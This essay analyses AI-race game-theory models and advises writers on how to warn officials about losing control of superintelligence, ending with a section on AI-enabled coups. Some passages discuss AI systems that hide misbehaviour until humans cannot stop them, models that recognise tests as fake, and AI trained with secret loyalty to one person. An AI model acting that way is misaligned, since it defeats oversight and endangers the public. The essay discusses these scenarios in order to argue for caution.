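Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, offer a more detailed model of two states that each either race or pause. Two of the seven authors, Risto Uuk and Aguirre, work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Anyone can check the algebra, but the assumptions deserve a careful look. The model has four main quantities:

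- C is the cost of lost control, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- W is the winner's advantage, or how much better off the winner of a safe race is than the loser. At W = 1, the loser gets nothing.
- s is the chance that a state keeps control if it wins, which is 100% for a state that pauses and 85% for one that races.
- Sigma is uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The higher it is, the less a lead or a burst of speed decides who wins.

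A state's expected payoff is:

P(win) × [s − (1 − s) × C] + P(lose) × [r × (1 − W) − (1 − r) × C]

Here r is the rival's value of s. Lost control costs both states C, whoever caused it.

In this model, a state that "pauses" still develops superintelligence, but with maximum safety, and somebody always wins. The model compares rushing with going carefully, not with a prohibition, under which nobody would build it. It also assumes that going carefully removes the whole risk. MIRI would reject that assumption for any project likely to start soon, and so would a speaker who says that nobody could control a superintelligence.

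The result depends on two thresholds for C. Above the cooperation threshold, a state prefers to pause if its rival pauses. Above the unilateral threshold, it prefers to pause even if its rival races. For a state whose chance of losing is L when both behave alike, they are:

- cooperation threshold = [W ÷ (1 − s)] × (1 − e^−B) × L − 1
- unilateral threshold = [s × W ÷ (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

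B stands for the speed gained by racing and equals (1 − s) ÷ sigma, with s at its racing value of 85%. Roussel and colleagues present the results as charts. The figures below were calculated for this report from the published formulas.

Take two equal rivals, with W = 1 and sigma = 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. A state that races against a pausing rival wins about 82% of the time, but each win carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Its expected payoff is about 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C), which falls below the 0.5 from pausing when C passes 1.59. If the rival races, racing too gives 0.425 − 0.15 × C. Pausing gives about 0.18 − 0.12 × C, because the pausing state still wins 18% of the time, and does so safely. Pausing is then better when C passes 8.86.

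| Case (equal rivals, 15% risk from racing) | Both race if C is below | Each pauses whatever the other does if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, sigma = 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| W = 0.7, sigma = 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| W = 1, sigma = 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |

Between the two figures in each row, trust decides.

### What each kind of message changes

The uncontrollability message mostly affects C, the amount a state would lose if control failed. A minister who imagines a costly accident might put C at 1, and one who imagines the end of his country might put it at 10 or 100. But "nobody would control it" is mainly a claim about how likely loss of control is, and the model fixes that risk at 15%. If a state came to believe that racing carried a 30% risk, with the same gain in speed, the thresholds for equal rivals would fall from 1.59 to 0.29 and from 8.86 to 3.06. A speaker who convinces officials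 that control will probably fail can therefore change their choice without making the catastrophe sound worse.

Avoiding talk of domination matters because such talk can raise states' estimates of W, the winner's advantage. Suppose both states estimate C at 1.2. If they think W is 0.7, C is above the cooperation threshold of 0.81, and each will pause as long as it trusts the other. If somebody then persuades them that the winner takes everything, the threshold rises to 1.59 and both race, even though their view of the danger hasn't changed. A speaker who describes superintelligence as both uncontrollable and the key to world domination could cancel out his own warning. He could also try to lower W directly, for example by supporting an agreement to share the benefits with whoever comes second.

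Stressing that success is uncertain raises sigma. With sigma at 0.2 instead of 0.1, a state that races against a careful rival wins about 68% of the time instead of 82%, so cutting corners helps it less. In this example, the change lowers the unilateral threshold more than reducing W to 0.7 does. But it is hard to warn officials that superintelligence may be close while also telling them that nobody really knows how to build it.

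Neither the 15% nor any value of C measures what governments think. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, many of whom gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Those surveys asked about AI in general, while the model needs the extra risk from racing. As evidence that governments' perceived C is rising, they cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 safety summit in Britain and President Biden's executive order of the same year. Polls and signatures show that many people worry, but they are little evidence of how a government would weigh losing control against winning. President Trump also revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In *The Selfish Moratorium* (2026), a popular essay on the model, the same team acknowledges that spending and rhetoric suggest the major powers still see more benefit than harm in racing.

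### Persuading only one side

The examples so far assume that both states see the danger the same way. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work, but their formulas can take a separate value of C for each state. Suppose a campaign persuades one of two equal rivals to put C at 10, while the other still puts it at 1. With W = 1 and sigma = 0.1, the persuaded state pauses whatever its rival does, because 10 is above 8.86. The other races whatever its rival does, because 1 is below 1.59, and it wins about 82% of the time. The risk of catastrophe falls only from 15% to about 12%.

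By its own estimate, the persuaded state gains little by pausing. Its expected payoff is −1.04 if it pauses and −1.08 if it races, compared with 0.5 if both states had paused. An official could reasonably complain that the warning had disarmed his own country.

But the other state doesn't need to become equally afraid. If it put C at 5, it would still race against a racing rival, but it would pause if it knew the persuaded state would pause. Thoroughly convincing one government lowers the value of C above which the other would pause from 8.86 to 1.59, provided the other can see the first one holding back. Abraham and colleagues also stress that the two countries need a shared assessment of the risk and a way to verify what the other is doing. In every version of their game, a country wants to speed up if it believes its rival will.

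The state that is behind is also harder to persuade. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both behave alike. With W = 1 and sigma = 0.1, the leader will pause on its own once C is above 1.35, but the laggard will race against a pausing leader until C reaches 3.56. If both put C at 2, the leader goes carefully while the laggard cuts corners to catch up, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". A speaker who addresses only the country with the best laboratories might therefore be addressing the government that least needs convincing.

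### When a bigger catastrophe doesn't deter

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that once a race is under way, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on it. Tan, a finance researcher, compares the payoffs of the country that deploys general AI first and the country that follows. If π is the chance that the AI is safe, V the value of the prize, D the cost of catastrophe and I the cost of the investment, then in a winner-takes-all race:

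- leader's payoff = π × V − (1 − π) × D − I
- follower's payoff = −(1 − π) × D

The catastrophe term appears in both lines, so it drops out when a country compares them. Leading is better than following whenever π × V is greater than I, however large D is. Suppose the chance of safety (π) is 50%, the investment (I) is 1 and the catastrophe (D) is 10. A country will deploy first to avoid coming second if the prize (V) is worth more than 2, although the gamble has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 12. A larger catastrophe widens the range between these two thresholds. Doubling it to 20, for example, raises the second threshold to 22 but leaves the first at 2. Tan calls this range the "suicide region" because countries deploy there even though they expect to lose on balance.

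This matches the right-hand column of the table in the August 2026 post, where the rival builds, so it does not contradict the stag hunt. Tan assumes that the rival will accelerate by default, which rules out mutual restraint, and contrasts this with the choice that Abraham and colleagues describe, which countries face before the race begins. The unilateral threshold of Roussel and colleagues exists only because a careful state sometimes wins and so prevents a catastrophe. A follower in Tan's model cannot prevent one. How far a warning can deter therefore depends on whether governments still think they can prevent each other from building.

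Tan's formulas also suggest that, during a race, telling officials "you will not control it" could change their decision, while vivid descriptions of extinction would not, because the size of the catastrophe drops out of the formulas. If officials think they have a 50% chance of ending up with a safe system, the prize has to be worth twice the investment for racing to be worthwhile. At 10% it has to be worth ten times as much, and at 1%, a hundred times. Even at 1%, someone who regards the prize as rule over the world may think it worth more than a hundred times the cost of the data centres.

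A warning can also add to the reason to race if it questions only the rival's control. A country that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to deploy first. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and calculates it as D × (own chance of safety − rival's chance of safety). With chances of 60% and 40%, the premium is 2 when D is 10, and 20 when D is 100. Because the premium grows with D, the people who fear catastrophe most then have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan sees this reasoning in Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who have all defended their companies' work partly by pointing to less trustworthy rivals. A speaker who warns Americans about careless Chinese laboratories, or Chinese officials about careless American ones, increases the premium. To avoid this, the message has to be that nobody, including the listener, would have control.

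### Accepting the prize and still refusing to race

The arguments so far are meant to reduce the expected value of the prize. *The Manhattan Trap* instead accepts the racers' central premise that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. It also assumes that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that racing is self-defeating under these assumptions, because a state would have to get past three dangers to benefit from winning.

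The first danger is war. A weapon that could defeat any military would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, so a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres and chip factories with cyber weapons or missiles before the project was finished, gambling that the conflict would stay limited. A state could avoid this if its rivals didn't understand superintelligence, but then it would have no reason to race against them. It could try to hide the project, but something so large would be hard to conceal. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to spare time for safety. In the RAND model of the United States and China in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the dominant outcome is likewise mutual sabotage, even though mutual cooperation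 brings the most economic growth.

The next danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is in general, but argue that the racers' own premise, that AI will give the winner a decisive advantage, makes it more likely. A decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in ability, since rivals could keep pace with gradual progress. Such a leap leaves little time to develop methods of control. The consequences would also be worse, because a system that could defeat every army could defeat its owner's. A speaker can use this argument against someone who thinks the advantage will be huge and the risk small.

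If the state avoids war and keeps control, it still faces a concentration of power at home. The few people in charge of the system would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so even an American project intended to protect democracy might end it.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. A state then does better on average by holding back if the chance that its rival will also hold back is more than one in nine. A low threshold like this is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could work even if inspections were far from perfect. Their conclusion is most plausible for a state that wants only to be safe, because winning the race would give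 it little that mutual restraint does not. A state that wants to dominate others has more to gain from racing alone.

*The Manhattan Trap* also contains a good counterexample to the uncontrollability message. Suppose that American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't, and that they consider Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction. They face a 10% chance of the worst outcome if they build and a 20% chance if they hold back, so they build even though they understand the danger. To change their decision, a speaker would have to convince them that the chance of losing control is above 20%, or an agreement would have to bring the chance of a Chinese project below 10%.

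### Leaders who fear defeat more than ruin

That example depends on leaders who regard defeat as no better than extinction, and some may. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, uses Tan's idea of a suicide region to argue that Washington and Beijing can both know the technology is unsafe and still race, because each considers certain defeat and the loss of sovereignty worse. In Roussel and colleagues' model, with W = 1, a state that considers defeat exactly as bad as lost control puts C at 0. This is below the cooperation threshold of 1.59, so the state would race even against an equal rival that had paused.

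People have disagreed about whether to risk catastrophe to avoid tyranny. *The Manhattan Trap* quotes the physicist Arthur Compton on the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. Compton thought it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. A commenter on *The Hopium Wars* thought much of the dispute over racing depends on how lost control compares with near-permanent authoritarianism, and suspected that Amodei considers authoritarianism much more likely. To persuade someone with that view, a speaker would have to argue that racing is a poor defence against tyranny, or that people can recover from tyranny but not from extinction.

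The models also treat each country as a single person, but the people who decide may want something different from the people they govern. Roussel and colleagues mention that an American president has to win elections every four years, which rewards short-term success over long-term caution. A company head may make a fortune from a race that makes everyone else less safe. The last danger in *The Manhattan Trap* is the clearest case, because a controlled superintelligence that ended democracy would be a disaster for most citizens but not for whoever controlled it. An ambitious leader could see this as another reason to build it.

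## Writing the message: order, words and comparisons

An ambitious leader will read a warning for what he can gain from it, so the writer has to consider how each sentence might tempt him. Most advice on this comes from people who have written such warnings and thought about how readers took them. They disagree on some points. Almost every change that makes a warning less tempting also makes it longer or leaves something out.

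### Messages that are risky alone

In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, Karnofsky describes two kinds of message that he would rather people did not spread in isolation. One is that AI is hugely important and may arrive soon. Many people who hear only this decide that they had better build it before others do. The other is that AI is dangerous, with no explanation of how, or an explanation of only the most obvious risks. This kind of warning also makes AI sound powerful, and it loses its effect over time. A reader who expects a crude sort of disaster may notice that it hasn't happened, decide that people exaggerated the danger, and favour going ahead at full speed.

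He would like people to spread six other messages:

- A misaligned AI would be in conflict with all humans, including the ones who built it.
- An AI could behave deceptively, so evidence that it is safe might mislead.
- Developers should demonstrate that a system is safe before they deploy it.
- Research on alignment is good for society.
- Companies and other institutions may need to act in unusual ways instead of following their normal incentives.
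- The world is not ready for this.

Only the message about conflict with all humans is directly relevant to someone who wants to build AI first. The message about deception keeps good news from undermining that warning. Karnofsky worries that after a few alarming incidents, developers will train their systems to stop misbehaving, and everyone will relax as the incidents become rarer. But the training might only have taught the systems to misbehave when nobody would notice, or when humans could no longer stop them. He compares this with the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean because he was unusually good at hiding his drug use. Anthropic's models recognized its simulated tests of 2026 as fake, which shows how hard such evidence can be to interpret.

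The other four messages do less to discourage a race. A minister can agree that the world isn't ready and still conclude that his own country should get ready first. Praise for alignment research may suggest that control is just a matter of funding. If evidence of safety can mislead, a writer who asks developers to demonstrate safety has to explain what would count as a demonstration.

Karnofsky wants people to understand the problem well enough to hold a reasonable position in a detailed argument, and he prefers repeated conversations with people who know the speaker to viral posts. This is good advice for someone with a newsletter or a patient friend, but it is less useful to someone with two minutes on television, who can perhaps get one of the six messages across and should choose the one about the builders.

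### How Karnofsky handled his own series

Karnofsky had spread the first risky message himself in his 2021 series *The Most Important Century*, which argued at length that AI could be a huge deal, and soon. He thought readers needed that point before they could understand the subject or do useful work on it, and he wanted critics to point out his mistakes. But he was nervous about the effect, so he took several precautions, which he explains in a footnote to the later post.

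Karnofsky chose a title about a century because he expected such a long time frame to excite the people he hoped to attract more than the people he worried about. Someone who wants an edge over a rival presumably thinks in years. He also raised misaligned AI in two pieces, one of them a guest piece devoted to it, before he discussed how soon transformative AI might come. Readers therefore read that AI might have dangerous goals of its own before they reached the forecasts most likely to make them hurry. He discussed at length why people overrate competition, and closed the series with his call to vigilance. He accepted invitations to appear on podcasts but didn't seek them, because he thought hosts who came to him would treat the subject more carefully.

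The order is the easiest of these precautions to copy, and it has little downside. Avoiding publicity has a bigger downside, because fewer people read the careful warning and louder writers give careless ones. Avoiding publicity also made more sense in 2021, when a writer could hope to keep the idea of very powerful AI from people who had not thought of it. Now that presidents talk about superintelligence, keeping quiet hides very little. Karnofsky doesn't claim to be sure that he got all the trade-offs right.

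### Denying the prize or granting it

Many readers already expect superintelligence to give power to whoever builds it. A writer can open by denying this, or by accepting it and then showing that nobody could keep that power.

A message can open by denying that advanced AI would give power to whoever builds it. Aguirre does this in the subtitle of *Control Inversion*, where he writes that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". Grace does it more cautiously in *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a 2023 essay for Time, when she writes that "the winner may be advanced AI itself". Someone who reads only this opening sentence still takes away the right idea, and nobody can quote it in favour of racing.

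Its weakness is that the writer has to win the argument about control straight away. A reader who trusts his engineers may not get to the second paragraph. He can also see companies and armies already gaining something from AI, so a writer who shortens Aguirre's claim to "AI doesn't give anyone power" makes it easy to refute. Aguirre's full wording avoids this problem, since he says that AI will "less and less" bestow power as it becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous.

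The other opening appears in AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a short article adapted from *The Manhattan Trap*. It begins with the four years when only the United States had the atomic bomb, which it says gave the country unparalleled influence. It then says that the arms race that followed brought America closer to destruction than ever before, and cites President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was "1 in 3 to even". Next it describes Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991", a permanent version of the dominance America had after the Soviet collapse, and only then calls this vision a mirage.

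*Keep the Future Human* takes a similar approach. Aguirre concedes that whoever develops general AI first could in principle gain "unstoppable power over all other actors". He then asks how the winner would stop everyone else from building the same thing, and how nuclear-armed governments would react as they watched. He finds no plausible way for any human group to win, and concludes that a race nobody stops will end in either catastrophic conflict or victory for AI.

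A writer who concedes that AI would bring a strategic advantage can start from what the reader believes. The reader can keep his forecast of how powerful AI will be, and he doesn't even have to agree that control is difficult, because a more powerful system would do more harm if it escaped.

But the most memorable lines then describe the prize. Someone who stops reading the AI Frontiers article after a few paragraphs has read about a monopoly on the bomb and an eternal 1991. The article also discusses the danger of war before loss of control. A racing state would meet the dangers in that order, but it leads the reader to picture, at first, a system that does what its owner wants. A writer whose main point is that nobody would have control should probably reverse the order and accept a less tidy story.

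The better opening depends mostly on whether the reader has already raised the subject of power. If he has said that his country must have superintelligence, denying without argument that it would bring a strategic advantage will sound evasive, so it is better to grant the point for a paragraph. If he hasn't, there is no reason to bring it up.

The same problem of order can arise in a message of only two sentences. *How to discuss AI Risks*, a guide to ordinary conversation from the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, suggests saying that many experts expect us to create AIs far smarter and more powerful than humans soon, and that this is concerning because there is a good chance we won't be able to control them. This summary is clear and free of jargon, but power comes first, as in Karnofsky's story about the friend. A speaker could join the two sentences by saying, "Many experts think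 we may soon build AIs that nobody can control, because they would be far smarter than we are." The AI's power is then the reason that control fails, so it's difficult to remember one without the other.

### Words that put somebody in charge

Most of the troublesome vocabulary implies an owner. The substitutes differ in how far they remove him.

| Usual wording | Who seems to be in control | Substitute | Who seems to be in control now |
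|---|---|---|---|
| decisive strategic advantage | The state or company that gets there first | a system that no government could overrule | The AI |
| world domination | A human ruler | humans losing the power to decide their future | No human |
| winning the AI race | The first developer | no winners | Nobody, though it is unclear why |
| arms race | States that command what they build | technology race | Still the developers |
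| weapon | Whoever aims it | a system that acts for itself | The AI |
| AI alignment | Unclear to most people | keeping AIs under human control | Humans, but it doesn't say which |

"Race" is the hardest of these words to avoid. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, draws on the theory that a metaphor highlights some features of its subject and hides others. Calling AI a race stresses speed and hides safety and ethics. It also implies a finish line and a prize that the winner keeps. Politicians make use of these associations. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who announced a Senate hearing by saying that America should "outrace them in innovation" instead of burdening developers with European-style rules. Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies in Beijing, complains that talk of a race makes it politically difficult to cooperate without appearing to concede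 an advantage. Contributors to a set of Cambridge University essays, covered in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, worry that describing AI as a race could make it one.

Several writers have tried to improve on the word "race". Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, finds that scholars tend to reject "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a particular weapon. Many prefer "technology race", which is more accurate but still implies a winner. A RAND paper divides the race into five: to develop general AI, to gain military power from it, to adopt it across the economy, to dominate the global AI market and its suppliers, and to manage large-scale risks. This helps an official who thinks there is only one contest and that speed decides it. But the paper also suggests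 that managing risk well could bring strategic advantage. Caution then becomes another way to beat China, and the official still hasn't been told that he might lose control of whatever he builds.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* has the blunt, memorable phrase "No Winners, Many Losers" in its subtitle. The phrase alone could refer to wasted money or damaged diplomacy, so a writer would need to add that nobody would control the result.

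There is still a good case for keeping the word "race". Companies and governments really are competing, and a writer who doesn't mention it will seem not to have noticed. Soares and Yudkowsky use "suicide race" so that readers hear about the competition and its likely result together. A sensible compromise is to say that people are racing but not that anyone could win.

The word "weapon" is easier to give up. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that policymakers fall into an "analogy trap" when they treat advanced AI as one more product, platform or piece of infrastructure. They would instead count certain systems as actors in society, alongside people, states and businesses, because of what the systems do. They don't claim that the systems are conscious or count as persons. A writer can apply this idea by sometimes making the AI the subject of a sentence,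 so that it "resists", "persuades" or "copies itself" and the reader notices another party that can affect the outcome. If people are always the subject, and they "use", "deploy" and "harness" AI, the reader will picture a tool.

Verbs like these can sound like science fiction, and Karnofsky worries that people will dismiss the concern as "lazy anthropomorphism" unless someone explains how an AI could come to have such aims. Calling AI an actor also doesn't imply that people shouldn't build it. Parra-Orlandoni and her colleagues, for example, want institutions that can accommodate these systems.

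The word "we" can also be misread. Grace notices that people who say "we" must sprint ahead usually mean researchers in the West, or those in one laboratory. An American official who reads "we could not control it" may take "we" to mean Americans, or perhaps his department's current staff, and think about hiring better people. "Nobody could control it, including the people who built it" is slightly longer but rules out that reading. "Keeping AIs under human control" is ambiguous in the same way, since he may assume that the humans are people on his own side.

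### Comparisons with and without an owner

A comparison can imply that somebody owns the AI, even after a writer has removed every mention of advantage. LawAI's *AI is Like…* collects 55 ways in which people describe AI, including as a weapon, a critical strategic asset, an alien, a successor to humanity and a usurper of human authority. It suggests that comparisons are more or less suitable for a purpose, rather than right or wrong. A writer warning about loss of control should check whether the thing AI is compared to has an owner, as a weapon does.

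The atomic bomb gave its owner influence, and people chose its targets. AI Frontiers corrects its comparison by pointing out that nuclear weapons need human operators, whereas superintelligence would act autonomously. But it does so well after the opening about American influence, and readers may remember the comparison better than the correction.

Hatz makes the best case for keeping the nuclear comparison. Her review of 43 works finds it useful in three ways that don't require AI to resemble a bomb. It supplies theories about deterrence and stability. It offers lessons from failures such as the Baruch Plan, under which nations would have handed dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. According to one of the works she reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The comparison also shows that leaders have seriously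 discussed giving up control of a powerful technology, which makes bold proposals for AI look less absurd. Policymakers already use the comparison, so a writer may have to address it anyway.

All three uses concern how governments responded to nuclear technology, so a writer can draw on nuclear history when discussing treaties and inspections and use something else to explain the danger. But readers who see "Baruch Plan" may think of the bomb anyway.

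Comparing AI to a pandemic conveys shared danger well, because a pandemic has no owner, spreads across borders and harms the country where it starts. But it describes an intelligent opponent poorly, because a virus doesn't make plans or pretend to be harmless, and people have lived through many pandemics. States have also developed diseases as weapons, so a determined reader can still see something worth owning. Karnofsky's impression is that people in national security take comparatively little interest in dangers that threaten the whole world at once, such as pandemics, so the comparison may be least effective with them, though they most need the warning.

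A rival species is closer to what most of these writers fear. Grace asks readers to imagine a species that is to humans what humans are to chimpanzees, and Aguirre describes general AI as a new species of intelligence. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* looks for historical cases in which a smarter and better organized newcomer rebuilt a domain to suit itself, and describes superintelligence as a system "more capable than us at holding power". That phrase could unsettle someone who prides himself on holding power. But readers may still think they could control such a species, because people breed and own many animals and, as Carlsmith pointed out, chimpanzees didn't get to design us. Readers may also remember that Hernán Cortés had local allies in Mexico, and hope to become allies of the AI.

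Another kind of comparison has an owner who loses control. Karnofsky borrows one from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. He can interview the applicants or give them a trial, but he can't check references. Some want to help him, some want to please him for now, and some want his money, and he has no good way to tell them apart. Karnofsky also uses King Lear, who had to judge, while he still had power, how his daughters would treat him once he gave it up. These comparisons may suit an ambitious reader better than a pandemic does, because they start with someone who has everything that reader wants and show that it doesn't help.

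These comparisons also leave room for luck, since the child might hire an honest manager. Grace's own comparison leaves more room for it. She imagines a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, which everyone could reach by stepping carefully. One person thinks of sprinting because he trusts himself to sprint more carefully than Bob. This shows very well why people race, and it suits a writer who thinks haste creates a serious chance of disaster. A writer who believes nobody could ever control a superintelligence shouldn't use it, because it implies that careful people can reach real riches.

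A message should not rely on a comparison alone to make its argument. In an experiment LawAI describes, people who read about crime as a "virus" were more open to public-health measures than people who read about it as a "beast", but most of the "virus" group still favoured tougher law enforcement.

### A paragraph rewritten

Suppose that a worried columnist writes this:

> Within a decade, superintelligence could be the most powerful weapon ever built. Whoever gets it first will have a decisive advantage over every rival and could dominate the world. America and China are already racing to win that prize. In the wrong hands, it would be extremely dangerous. It might even escape human control.

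Here is a version that makes the loss of control its main point, with the price of each change.

| First draft | Rewrite | What the rewrite loses |
|---|---|---|
| Within a decade, superintelligence could be the most powerful weapon ever built. | Within a decade, companies could build AI that nobody can control, because it would outthink people in almost every field. | The military uses of AI, which help to explain why governments care |
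| Whoever gets it first will have a decisive advantage over every rival and could dominate the world. | Whoever builds it first would probably lose control of it, and could not make it obey or stop it from harming them. | The possibility that control holds and the winner really does dominate everyone else |
| America and China are already racing to win that prize. | Companies in America and China are making AI more capable faster than anyone is learning to control it. | The rivalry between the two governments, which any agreement would have to settle |
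| In the wrong hands, it would be extremely dangerous. | The country that built it would be in as much danger as its rivals. | Misuse by criminals or dictators whose AI does obey them |
| It might even escape human control. | Good test results would not prove it safe, because an AI with aims of its own would have reason to behave well until nobody could stop it. | The simple picture of an escape, which readers grasp at once |

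The rewrite keeps "within a decade", so readers still learn that something important is near, but it is now a loss of control. The columnist should use "probably" in the second line only if he believes it. Otherwise, he should write that there is a serious risk.

The third line leaves out the rivalry, which is worth restoring because readers will otherwise wonder why everyone doesn't simply stop. A short addition such as "and each government fears that the other will get there first" explains why they don't, without suggesting that either would benefit.

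The loss in the second line raises a question of honesty. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares argues against replacing the real worry with safer topics, such as lost jobs or bioterrorism. He thinks people are good at spotting the substitution, and that the sanitized arguments never quite make sense because the speaker considers them secondary. They also lead to the wrong remedies, since rules against deepfakes won't stop anyone from building superintelligence. In his experience, people respond better to candour. He recalls a dinner at which people concerned about AI brought up terrorists, and an elected official replied that he was more worried about self-improving AI that could wipe everyone out.

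The rewritten paragraph doesn't change the subject, which is what Soares objects to. But a columnist comes close to doing that if he believes a controlled superintelligence would let its owner dominate the world and never mentions it. Readers will meet the argument elsewhere and wonder why he left it out. He can put it further down and say in the same sentence how unlikely control is, and he should answer honestly if anyone asks.

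### Signs of a bad draft

The quickest way to check a draft is to delete its last sentence and see whether it still warns about losing control. Readers skim and editors often cut from the bottom, so a writer can't count on anyone seeing the final line. Without that line, the original column becomes an advertisement, because it ends by describing a mighty weapon that would be dangerous in the wrong hands and doesn't suggest that the right hands would have trouble controlling it. The rewrite passes because it still warns that the builder would probably lose control.

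Another check is to replace "superintelligence" with "the atomic bomb". If the argument still works, the writer has described something that people own. The argument about China in *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, a post on the EA Forum, fails this check despite the post's very clear title. The post argues that an American superintelligence would threaten to cripple China's ability to strike back, which would drive Beijing to extreme measures, so victory guarantees America's nuclear destruction. In that argument, the system does what the Americans want, so a planner who thought he could hide the project or survive the retaliation would see a strong reason to build one.

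Another bad sign is a message that attributes all the danger to somebody else, such as a careless rival or the "wrong hands". Most readers don't consider themselves careless, so they will conclude that they should build the technology first.

A draft may also depend on a single obstacle that could later appear solved. In a comment on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the computer scientist Wei Dai asks why Yudkowsky rests his whole argument on the claim that alignment is hard. Yudkowsky thinks that our institutions can't tell real alignment work from bogus work. Dai replies that policymakers then can't tell that Yudkowsky is right either, and that a few years of apparent progress could undo his whole case. Karnofsky's point about misleading evidence partly answers this objection. Dai would rather give other reasons to slow down as well. A warning with several reasons is harder to undo,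 but some of those reasons, such as the danger of war or tyranny, concern AI that somebody controls, so a writer who adds them has to mention the prize again.

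## Deciding what to say about people who would use AI to seize power

The danger of tyranny is hard to fit into a warning that nobody would control a superintelligence. Many people who fear losing control of AI also fear that a company, a faction or a government will control it and use it to take over. A listener who hears both warnings may well be puzzled, because nobody can stage a coup with a system that nobody can control. If somebody can control it, the builder might get what he wants, and the listener has a new reason to make sure that the builder is on his side.

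### Why AI could make coups easier

The main published case for worrying about people using AI to seize power is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI. They start from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to carry out policies, and any of these people can refuse. A leader who could replace them with AI would no longer need their cooperation, and strikes or civil disobedience might achieve nothing.

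AI could come to serve one person in several ways. A head of state might openly demand its loyalty. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival hurries to buy robot soldiers that obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. The loyalty might also be secret. A chief executive who had replaced his engineers with obedient AI could order it to make the next generation loyal to him, and each generation could do the same to the next until armies were using AI with that hidden loyalty. Or he could keep the best AI to himself and use it to design weapons or hack into military robots. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which is about companies' internal use of AI, describes a similar danger from an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to their company's newest system.

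The plotters wouldn't have to defeat an army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Davidson counted 400 attempted coups in the second half of the twentieth century, of which more than 200 succeeded. He doesn't expect anyone today to plot to seize the United States. He thinks it more likely that someone who already has a lot of influence will keep trying to double it, and realize only late in the process that he could take the rest.

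80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* adds slower routes to concentrated power. For example, if AI companies came to provide most of a government's revenue, that government would have less reason to look after its citizens. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that if growth kept accelerating, a small early lead could become a huge one even if every country followed the same growth path.

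None of this shows that a takeover is likely. Successful coups almost never happen in mature democracies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects that concentrated power is not in itself a catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one must explain why the usual checks on abuse would fail. Forethought's explanation is that those checks work because rulers need people. But this applies only once AI is far more capable than today's and institutions have given it the jobs of soldiers and officials without adequate safeguards. Davidson thinks a takeover probably won't happen, because power is widely spread and people can see the danger coming. He declined to give a percentage, though he wasn't confident enough to put the chance for the United States below 1%. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, put it "a fair bit higher".

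### How both warnings can be true

A plotter may need less capable AI than a state that wants to conquer its rivals, because he can turn his own country's forces against it. Forethought's argument requires AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks such as strategic planning and hacking. That falls short of superintelligence, so there might be a period when AI is capable enough for a coup and still obeys. A speaker could then say that people may control AI of that kind, but that nobody would control what comes after it. This distinction isn't sharp, since Forethought also imagines one person with access to millions of superintelligent systems. This answer also makes it less useful to argue that an AI weak enough to obey would be too weak to defeat a well-armed state, because a plotter inside the state might not have to defeat it.

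The warnings can also describe mutually exclusive outcomes. Suppose that, if humans keep control of AI, there is a 20% chance that somebody uses it to seize power permanently. A speaker who thinks there is a 70% chance of losing control should then put the chance of a lasting human dictatorship at 6%, which is 20% of the remaining 30%. A speaker who puts the chance of losing control at 10% should put it at 18%. The two agree about what people would do with obedient AI but disagree about which outcome is more likely.

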